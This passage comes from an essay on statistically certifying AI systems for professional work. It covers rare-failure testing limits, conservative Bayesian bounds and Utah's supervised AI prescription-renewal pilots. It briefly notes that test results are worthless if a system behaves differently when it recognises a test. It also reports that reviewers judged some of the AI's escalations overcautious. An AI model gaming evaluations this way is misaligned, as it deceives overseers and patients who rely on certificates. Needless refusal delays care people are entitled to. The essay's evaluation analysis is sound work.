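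In one set of tests, the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for planning but too crude for a decision near the passing score, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

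The experiments covered dangerous chemical and biological instructions and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, so the estimates may not be as accurate for misdiagnoses. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000 and relied on the assumption that test requests and real requests come from the same source.

The first step requires many answers, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands. Angell and colleagues reduced the number 10- to 20-fold by steering the model towards bad answers and then reweighting the results, as evaluators can do with failures from a search. This method worked for invented facts and flattery as well as harmful instructions, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability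 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who can collect only a fixed number of answers will therefore usually learn more from new cases and wordings than from repeating the same prompt.

### The limits of testing

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing, however good the tests are. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

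Developers could instead extrapolate from a record of successful repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the flight target only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, they calculate that the chance of getting through another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

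*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore only 50%. The same formula works for numbers of cases. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of handling the next 3,000 without one, but only a 0.3% chance of handling the next million without one.

Most professional standards are much less demanding than aviation's. If competent physicians make a serious error in 2% of cases, an evaluator can use a few hundred or a few thousand cases to compare a system with them. The limits of testing matter for rare catastrophes, such as a fatal dose that a careful pharmacist would let through once in a career.

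AI systems also benefit from an exception that Butler and Finelli allow. If a system receives few inputs and each takes very little time to test, a short test can cover years of use. They calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, could reach the flight target in 16 days. A developer can likewise run a million legal questions through many copies of a model at once. But as Butler and Finelli also point out, somebody has to decide whether each answer is right. At an hour per case, which is less than GDPval's graders took for each comparison, grading 3,000 cases would take one expert about 75 working weeks, and grading 30,000 would take more than 14 years.

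### Using what the evaluator already knows

Evaluators usually have some evidence about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that evidence with the test results. But a slightly optimistic starting belief can decide the outcome when failures are too rare to correct it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reduces this danger by requiring only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Many complete sets of beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

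Let *w* be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most *g*, and let *b* be the limit that the system has to meet. After *n* clean cases, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

*w*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*w*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a limit of 1 in 1,000, with *g* at 1 in 10,000.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
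|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong prior evidence can thus reduce the testing well below the 3,000 cases that the rule of three requires, while weak evidence increases it. The reduction disappears quickly once failures occur. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues involving 43 failures, the conservative method needed more than ten times as much testing as the standard methods. This single belief can also never support a claim that the failure rate is below *g*, however long the system runs without failure.

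For self-driving vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying the 90% with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. A language model that gives legal advice has no obvious equivalent. The developer's track record could also help justify the 90%, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it provides little support. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes in a row on sufficiently similar systems.

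Updates raise the same problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues allow some evidence to carry over if the assessor has reason to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version passed with 830 clean cases and an initial confidence of 90%. By their formula, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 240 more clean cases. One who is only 80% sure needs about 2,200, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has much weaker grounds for trusting the new version than for trusting the old one.

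### A proposal for statistical certificates

The two-stage scheme that Levy and Perl proposed in April 2026 would turn this kind of calculation into a legal instrument. Their example of the second stage, in which engineers test the system against a public authority's limit, is a car's emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians:

1. The tester takes a random set of images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, and creates many altered copies of each, with disturbances such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise.
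2. For each copy, the tester records how much confidence the network gives to its most favoured wrong answer.
3. The tester fits a normal distribution to these figures and calculates how much of it lies beyond the point at which the network would give the wrong answer.
4. The tester averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is within the authority's limit.

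The authority can also divide the limit among the disturbances, giving each a share based on how often drivers encounter it. A scratched lens may cause more errors than glare but affect fewer journeys.

The example is a proof of concept without measured results. Its target of one failure in a billion hours shows how hard the second stage would be. Levy and Perl propose calculating the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for sampling error, and note that developers can work out the sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. A test with no failures could support the same limit with about 4.6 billion images. Both figures treat the limit as a rate per image, but the target is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the limit per image would have to be much stricter.

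Using the normal distribution reduces the work within each image, because the tester can calculate the chance of errors that never occurred in the sample. But a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples can't confirm that the distribution still fits that far out. In checks on small networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations, which is impressive for common errors, but 1% is ten million times the braking system's limit.

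Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that language models often fail the check for a normal distribution when testers introduce typing errors. The certificate also becomes invalid when conditions move outside the declared range. An engineer can define a range for glare much more easily than for everything a frightened tenant might ask a legal adviser. The scheme therefore seems better suited to narrow tasks, such as reading one type of scan, than to a whole profession.

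### What breaks the calculations

All these methods depend on the sample resembling real use. Suppose a legal system mishandles 2% of questions about eviction, and these make up 10% of real requests but only 1% of the test. This problem will cause failures in 1 in 500 real requests but only 1 in 5,000 test cases, on average. The system then has a 55% chance of completing 3,000 test cases without a failure, although it fails twice as often in real use as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows. For kinds of work that the test leaves out entirely, the evaluator has to rely on the coverage bounds.

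The cases must also be independent. If an evaluator words each of 300 cases in ten ways, and the ten versions of a case tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 prompts provide little more information than 300 cases would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 1% than to 0.1%. Running the same 300 cases on ten copies of the system adds just as little. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that failures in a row require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

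Correlated errors are also a problem for developers who use one AI system to check another, because the checker can miss errors that both systems make. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder for everyone. Two language models trained on similar text probably share even more weaknesses. To show that a pair fails together in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, an evaluator would have to test the pair on about 30,000 cases, the same number needed for a single system.

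If graders notice only 80% of failures, a clean record of 3,000 cases provides only as much evidence as 2,400 perfectly graded ones, and the evaluator needs 3,750 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If graders never notice a certain type of failure, no number of cases will reveal it. An evaluator can estimate the share of failures that graders catch by planting known errors among the answers. If the graders catch all of 50 typical planted errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they catch at least 94% of such errors. Graders may also fail good answers. If they do so once in every 200, they will report about 15 failures in 3,000 flawless cases, so an expert should review every reported failure.

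Repeated attempts weaken the 95% limit just as they weaken a passing score. A developer who submits 14 versions that each fail once in 1,000 cases has a 51% chance that at least one will get through 3,000 new cases without a failure. The evaluator can limit this chance by requiring more cases without a failure on each attempt. If a system with that failure rate has a 2.5% chance of passing the first test, 1.25% the second, and so on, the total chance can never exceed 5%. The first attempt then requires about 3,700 cases without a failure, the second about 4,400, and each later attempt about 700 more than the one before. This adds only a modest burden for an honest developer, while making it harder to pass by luck through repeated attempts.

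Finally, a limit calculated from last year's requests may not hold this year. A new drug, a change in the tax code or an influx of inexperienced users can make a rare failure common. The evaluator should record the mix of cases used to calculate the limit, and recalculate the limit when that mix changes. None of these calculations is reliable if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

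## Supervised practice in stages

Even after good tests, an AI system's first real clients will bring cases the tests didn't cover. The system can handle them under supervision that loosens in stages, much as a medical resident does. At first a professional approves every piece of work before it takes effect. Later the professional reviews all the work after it takes effect, and eventually reviews only a sample. The cases are real, so the evaluator doesn't have to worry about whether the test resembles practice. The first stage also exposes clients to little risk, as long as the supervisor catches the errors.

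Utah was the first American state to try this with prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to waive a state rule for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. This is a temporary waiver rather than a licence, though the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists a "digital residency" as part of one possible route to licensing AI. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

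### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, runs the first pilot under an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The parties signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It lets the AI renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already written it, but not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, asthma inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

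A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about symptoms, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Supervision loosens in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
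2. For the next 1,000, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews each one afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no numerical threshold for the AI to meet. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

The state later tightened the first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original list, the first phase will require at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250.

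This is a big improvement. If blood thinners make up 4% of requests, the AI could have started renewing them without prior review after about ten reviewed cases under the original rule. With 95% confidence, ten flawless cases rule out only error rates above 26%, while 250 flawless cases rule out rates above 1.2%.

### What the first phase found

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers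 judged 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

So out of every 100 requests, reviewers questioned about six renewals and nine escalations, and agreed with the AI on the other 85. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and delays the patient, while a bad renewal can put someone in hospital. The state's data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, therefore called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. If it does, the existing reviews will apply only to the older version.

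The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physicians saw only renewals that a colleague had questioned, so they could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If they had also seen the renewals the first physicians approved and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have supported only 86% of the AI's recommendations. The sample was also small. Even with 250 requests, the 91% figure would have had a margin of error of about four percentage points.

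About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

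### Testing Legion Health's thresholds

Legion Health's pilot is narrower and has explicit passing scores. Its AI renews psychiatric maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. In a comparison of the two pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the passing scores as over 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and over 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

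Over 98% of 250 means at most four disagreements, and over 99% of 1,000 means at most nine. The same binomial arithmetic that gives limits on failure rates also gives the chance of passing:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first threshold | Passes the second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

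The first threshold separates good and bad systems poorly. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% passes about one time in eight, while one with a rate of 1% fails about 11% of the time.

The second threshold is much better at catching weak systems, but by then prescriptions are going straight to patients. If physicians dispute 3% of decisions, 1,000 requests would produce about 30 disagreements. The system can no longer pass after the tenth, which would come after about 333 requests on average. A rule that returned the system to full review at that point would protect roughly 667 patients from unchecked decisions.

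Doctronic's pilot produced agreement rates of 85%, 91% and 97%, depending only on whether an overcautious escalation counted as a disagreement and whether a second physician could overrule the first. All three would fall short of Legion's first threshold, but the comparison depends on these counting rules, so an evaluator should settle them before the first case.

### New prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing the first prescription. It can choose only from pre-approved skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

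According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI has issued them. In the third, they review a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a somewhat different scheme for pilots of this kind. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move on after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (conditions that require the AI to refuse or escalate). Reviews then become weekly, and later monthly on at least 10% of cases.

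Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in earlier real cases. That is close enough to the 95% threshold for luck to affect the result. If the evaluator applied the threshold to 100 patients, a system with a true disagreement rate of 8% would have an 18% chance of passing.

The ban on missed hard stops is a much stricter test only if enough patients have one. If only five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, a system could catch all five and still have a true miss rate as high as 45%. Evaluators could add test patients who mention a pregnancy late in the conversation or describe it indirectly, and intercept any prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy.

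The table shows the latest reported position of each clinical pilot discussed here.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | Still in phase one in mid-2026; the initial term ended in October 2026, and continuing requires a new decision by the state |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Has an agreement with the state; must pass both thresholds before monthly sampling |
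| Nolla Health | Diagnose milder acne and prescribe topical drugs | Started in autumn 2026; runs until 5 October 2027 |
| August AI | Renew routine prescriptions | Had not started by 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic floor therapy for women | Had not started by 8 October 2026 |

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps getting refills without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

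The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

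The reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension in phase one, but it doesn't address the board's deeper objection about what happens once physicians stop checking in advance. The board was also right that it should have been told earlier, since a licensing board knows how prescribing goes wrong and would have been easy to consult.

Critics had also pointed out that Doctronic's AI could renew drugs without seeing the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three responses in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May: require Doctronic to obtain the record or see the patient by video, encourage this without requiring it, or change nothing. It recommended the second option. On a patient's first or second visit, Doctronic would suggest retrieving the record or booking a free video appointment, and would note the reason if the patient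 declined both.

The office's best argument was that a strict requirement would be most likely to exclude people without a primary care provider, who make up 22% of Utah adults according to an estimate it cited. It also pointed out that human prescribers often lack a full record. Covering physicians approve queues of refills with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval.

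The memorandum also argues, less convincingly, that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring laboratory results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. To its credit, the office responded to specific criticisms from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the FAQ confirms that flecainide and butalbital are now off the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the office proposed bleeding questions before every refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and further reviews twice a year.

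### Why agreement is not correctness

All these pilots use physicians' agreement as their main measure of safety. In a 25 June letter to the Utah board, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to work independently. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much.

Physicians' deference to an AI could greatly raise its chance of passing Legion's first threshold. Suppose that 4% of the AI's decisions are wrong. Physicians deciding for themselves would notice three quarters of these errors, giving a disagreement rate of 3% and a 13% chance of passing. If the same physicians see the AI's decision first and tend to accept it, they may notice only a quarter. The disagreement rate is then 1% and the chance of passing is 89%, even though the AI makes just as many errors. Nobody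 has published a measurement of this effect in the Utah pilots, so it could be much smaller than in this example.

Reviewers may also have a reason to agree with the AI. Doctronic's physicians supplied the first-phase data, and an employee who rejects many renewals delays the company's progress to the next phase. That doesn't mean they were dishonest, and they did criticise 31% of the AI's escalations as overcautious. But that criticism also favours the company, since it supports approving more renewals. The state has started a third-party evaluation of the reported data.

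The AI and the reviewer can also miss the same thing because they see the same information. In Doctronic's results, reviewers judged renewals from what the AI had gathered. The memorandum lists facts that a dispensing record may omit, such as a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. If the patient doesn't mention the hospital's decision, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the pilot would count this as agreement even though the patient gets the wrong drug.

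Disagreement isn't always an error either, because competent physicians differ. Suppose two careful physicians disagree on 5% of renewals. A system that decides as well as a third will also disagree with a reviewer about 5% of the time, and will have less than a 1% chance of passing Legion's first threshold. A threshold that requires more agreement than physicians have with one another is therefore easiest to meet when reviewers defer to the system. According to Utah's slides for the board, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better comparison than a fixed percentage, but it is convincing only if the reviewers reached their decisions independently.

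### Blinded review and patient follow-up

Blinded double review would remove much of the deference. It could work like this:

1. Two physicians with no financial tie to the company review the case separately, without seeing the AI's decision. At least one of them also sees the patient's full health record or speaks to the patient.
2. Each decides whether to renew, refuse or ask for more information, and records how harmful the wrong choice would be.
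3. A third physician settles any difference between them.
4. The evaluator compares the result with the AI's decision.

In Nolla's first stage under the state's scheme, two independent physicians review the AI's prescriptions, but the review isn't blind because they are approving what the AI has already written. Blinding the review would take little more time. At ten minutes per review, two physicians would need a total of about 83 hours for 250 cases, plus some time for the third physician. In later stages, the evaluator could use blinded review on a random sample that includes renewals, refusals and escalations.

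Blinded physicians can still share a mistaken belief or lack the same fact, so the evaluator also needs to find out what happened to the patients. After 30 and 90 days, the evaluator could check whether they took the drug, had side effects, went to hospital or had another physician stop the treatment. The evaluator should ask the same questions of patients whose renewals the AI refused, because going without a drug can be as dangerous as taking the wrong one. The American College of Physicians similarly wants evaluations to check for missed problems, medication errors, wrongful refusals and worse results for underserved groups.

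Detecting a rise in rare harms takes far more patients than the early phases provide. Suppose that one patient in 500 suffers serious harm after a physician renews a prescription, and the AI doubles that risk. An evaluator would need roughly 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among Doctronic's first 250 patients, the doubled risk would mean an average of one serious harm instead of 0.5. Early follow-up can therefore reveal particular mistakes, but it can't establish that the rate of harm is acceptable, so follow-up has to continue after the system moves to the next stage.

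### Moving up, stopping and going back

Supervision should be reduced on the basis of performance, not because a set date has arrived. Utah's FAQ states that a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance, and that a severe adverse event in a pilot such as Nolla's triggers an immediate return to full physician review. The company must report such an event within 24 hours. These rules are sensible, but severe events are rare and some are never discovered. The evaluator should also return a system to closer supervision when milder errors accumulate, when disagreements with blinded reviewers exceed a preset limit, or when the developer changes the model in a way that could affect its decisions.

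A return to advance review can be limited to the affected work. If the AI starts mishandling blood thinners, physicians can resume advance review of those while it continues to renew allergy tablets. Doctronic's drug groups already make this possible. But a fault in the way the AI takes a medical history would affect every group, so all of them should return to advance review.

Reviewing only a sample delays the discovery of rare problems. If physicians randomly review 5% of renewals, the first bad renewal they examine will be, on average, the AI's twentieth. At 10% it will be the tenth. If the AI makes 2,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, physicians reviewing 5% would wait an average of ten months to see a dangerous one, and might still fail to recognise it. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and only 2% of allergy renewals would be a better use of the same hours.

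Returning to full review also requires enough physicians. At ten minutes each, reviewing 2,000 renewals a month takes about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time physicians. A company that has let its reviewers go will face pressure to keep an unsafe system running, because stopping it would leave patients without their medicine. Before supervision loosens, an evaluator should therefore ask the company to demonstrate that it can restore full review within a day.

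## Checking that the certificate predicts performance

Supervised practice also produces a record of how systems that passed the tests perform with real clients, which an evaluator can use to check whether the certificate predicts performance. If high-scoring systems do no better in practice than low-scoring ones, the certificate misleads the people who rely on it.

### Stating the claims and checking the weakest

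*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, sets out a method for such checks. The certifier first writes down every claim that connects a candidate's performance to the decision, then judges how plausible each one is. Kane does not consider an interpretation valid if it is vague or rests on doubtful assumptions. The claim "This system is competent at medicine" therefore fails at the first step, because it is too vague for anyone to tell what evidence would count against it.

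A better certificate might state that a particular version of a system tells adult callers whether they need urgent care, and makes serious errors no more often than a minimally competent triage nurse. That statement depends on at least five claims:

| Claim | How it could be false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders noticed the serious errors | Plausible errors got past them | Plant known errors among the answers |
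| The error rate in the test applies to all the calls covered | The test left out difficult kinds of call | Draw a random sample of real calls |
| Callers give the system the facts it needs | Frightened callers leave out a symptom | Have members of the public use it |
| Callers understand and follow the advice | They ignore it or pick out the wrong part | Follow up after the call |
| Certifying at this passing score does less harm than refusing | The score is too lenient or too strict | Compare scores with results in practice |

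It makes sense to start with the weakest claim. Suppose four of the five claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the fifth has a 60% chance, and they are independent. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or 49%. Raising one of the strong claims to 99% increases that chance to only 51%, while raising the weak one to 80% increases it to 65%. Evaluators may be tempted to start with a stronger claim, because regrading answers is much easier than finding out what callers did next.

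Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns, whether a score means what people take it to mean and whether a particular use of it is justified. An AI certificate needs a separate study of each, because an evaluator could prove that a system matches a triage nurse and the certificate could still do harm if hospitals responded by closing the nurses' line.

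### What exam scores predict for physicians

Researchers have linked physicians' exam scores to their patients' later outcomes. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, studied 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania. All 2,525 treating physicians had trained abroad. A score 20 points higher (roughly one standard deviation) on the clinical knowledge part of the licensing exam was associated with about 4% fewer deaths.

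*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in about 455,000 hospital stays under 6,898 newly trained hospital physicians. Patients of physicians in the top quarter of board exam scores were 8% less likely to die within a week than patients of those in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all the patients died within a week, so the difference is roughly three deaths per thousand patients.

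The same study found no such link for the ratings supervisors gave these physicians during residency. This weakens the case for relying on supervised practice alone. Supervisors may be reluctant to give colleagues low ratings, but their opinions of an AI system could have the same problem.

Tests of conduct can also predict problems. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities*, followed 3,424 Canadian physicians who had taken an exam in which actors played patients. Physicians who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more complaints that regulators considered justified.

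These effects are useful on average but far too small to pick out a dangerous individual. They may also be partly due to other differences, since people with high scores may get jobs in better hospitals.

All three studies also leave out people who never passed the exam. This lowers the correlation between score and quality of practice, though only modestly when most candidates pass. Suppose that both are normally distributed and that their correlation among all candidates is 0.5. Among practitioners, the correlation is about 0.33 if only the top half pass and about 0.44 if 90% pass. The bigger gap in the evidence is at the passing score itself, because a steady relationship among people who passed is compatible with either a sharp drop in quality just below that score or no drop at all.

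Evaluators can avoid this problem with AI systems by having a system that failed draft answers that no client sees. A board cannot do the equivalent with a failed graduate, such as asking them to shadow a hospital for a year.

### The model alone and the model with a patient

For AI systems, the third and fourth claims in the table may be the weakest. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested both claims with 1,298 British adults in a randomised study published in 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three physicians wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other physicians listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The participants imagined they were the patient. Some could consult one of three language models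 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

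The transcripts show two separate problems. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, often because users had given them incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Second, participants failed to recognise the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one model response sent the user to emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

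Neither of the usual tests would have predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it handled that scenario correctly. When language models playing patients replaced the participants, they did better than real people, and their success at identifying conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success. An evaluator who relies on simulated clients could therefore certify a system that real clients can't use.

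The study's models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. People imagining a headache may also try less hard than people who have one. The most important limitation for a certificate is that the study compared the models with internet searches rather than with a professional. Patients also leave things out when they talk to nurses, but nurses know what to ask. A third option in which participants phoned a triage nurse would have shown how far the models fell below the professional standard.

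### Trials in clinics

Other trials have been more favourable. The largest is MASAI, a breast-screening trial in Sweden that Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. In the trial, about 106,000 women had either this double reading or a process in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. The AI process found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for double reading. It required 44% fewer readings and caused almost no increase in false alarms.

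Finding more cancers is an ambiguous result, because some of them might never have caused trouble. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next and include those the screening missed. The results, published in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it. The confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, just inside the 20% increase that the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. This is good evidence that radiologists using AI can read many fewer scans without missing more cancers, though it doesn't establish that they would miss fewer.

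*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. A system built on an OpenAI model checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. With the system, 3.8% of patients later reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so it takes far more patients to detect a change in recovery than a change in errors.

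In both trials a clinician made the final decision, so the results support certifying AI as an assistant in that arrangement. Performance depends heavily on the arrangement. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone. A certificate earned by a system working alone therefore predicts little about how a clinician will perform with it, and vice versa. None of this evidence shows whether a score predicts performance, because each trial tested only one system. Testing that would require several systems with different scores. Utah's figures on agreement with physicians have the same limitation.

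### How many miles are enough?

Driving has the most outcome data of any work that AI does without a human in charge. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much an evaluator would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 / 0.0000000109, by the rule of three). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

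A real fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, and the requirement then grows enormously. To find the miles needed to show that vehicles are better than people, Kalra and Paddock use

*n* = *v* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *v*)]²

where *h* is the human failure rate and *v* the vehicles' true rate. The figure 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

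| What the evaluator wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million |
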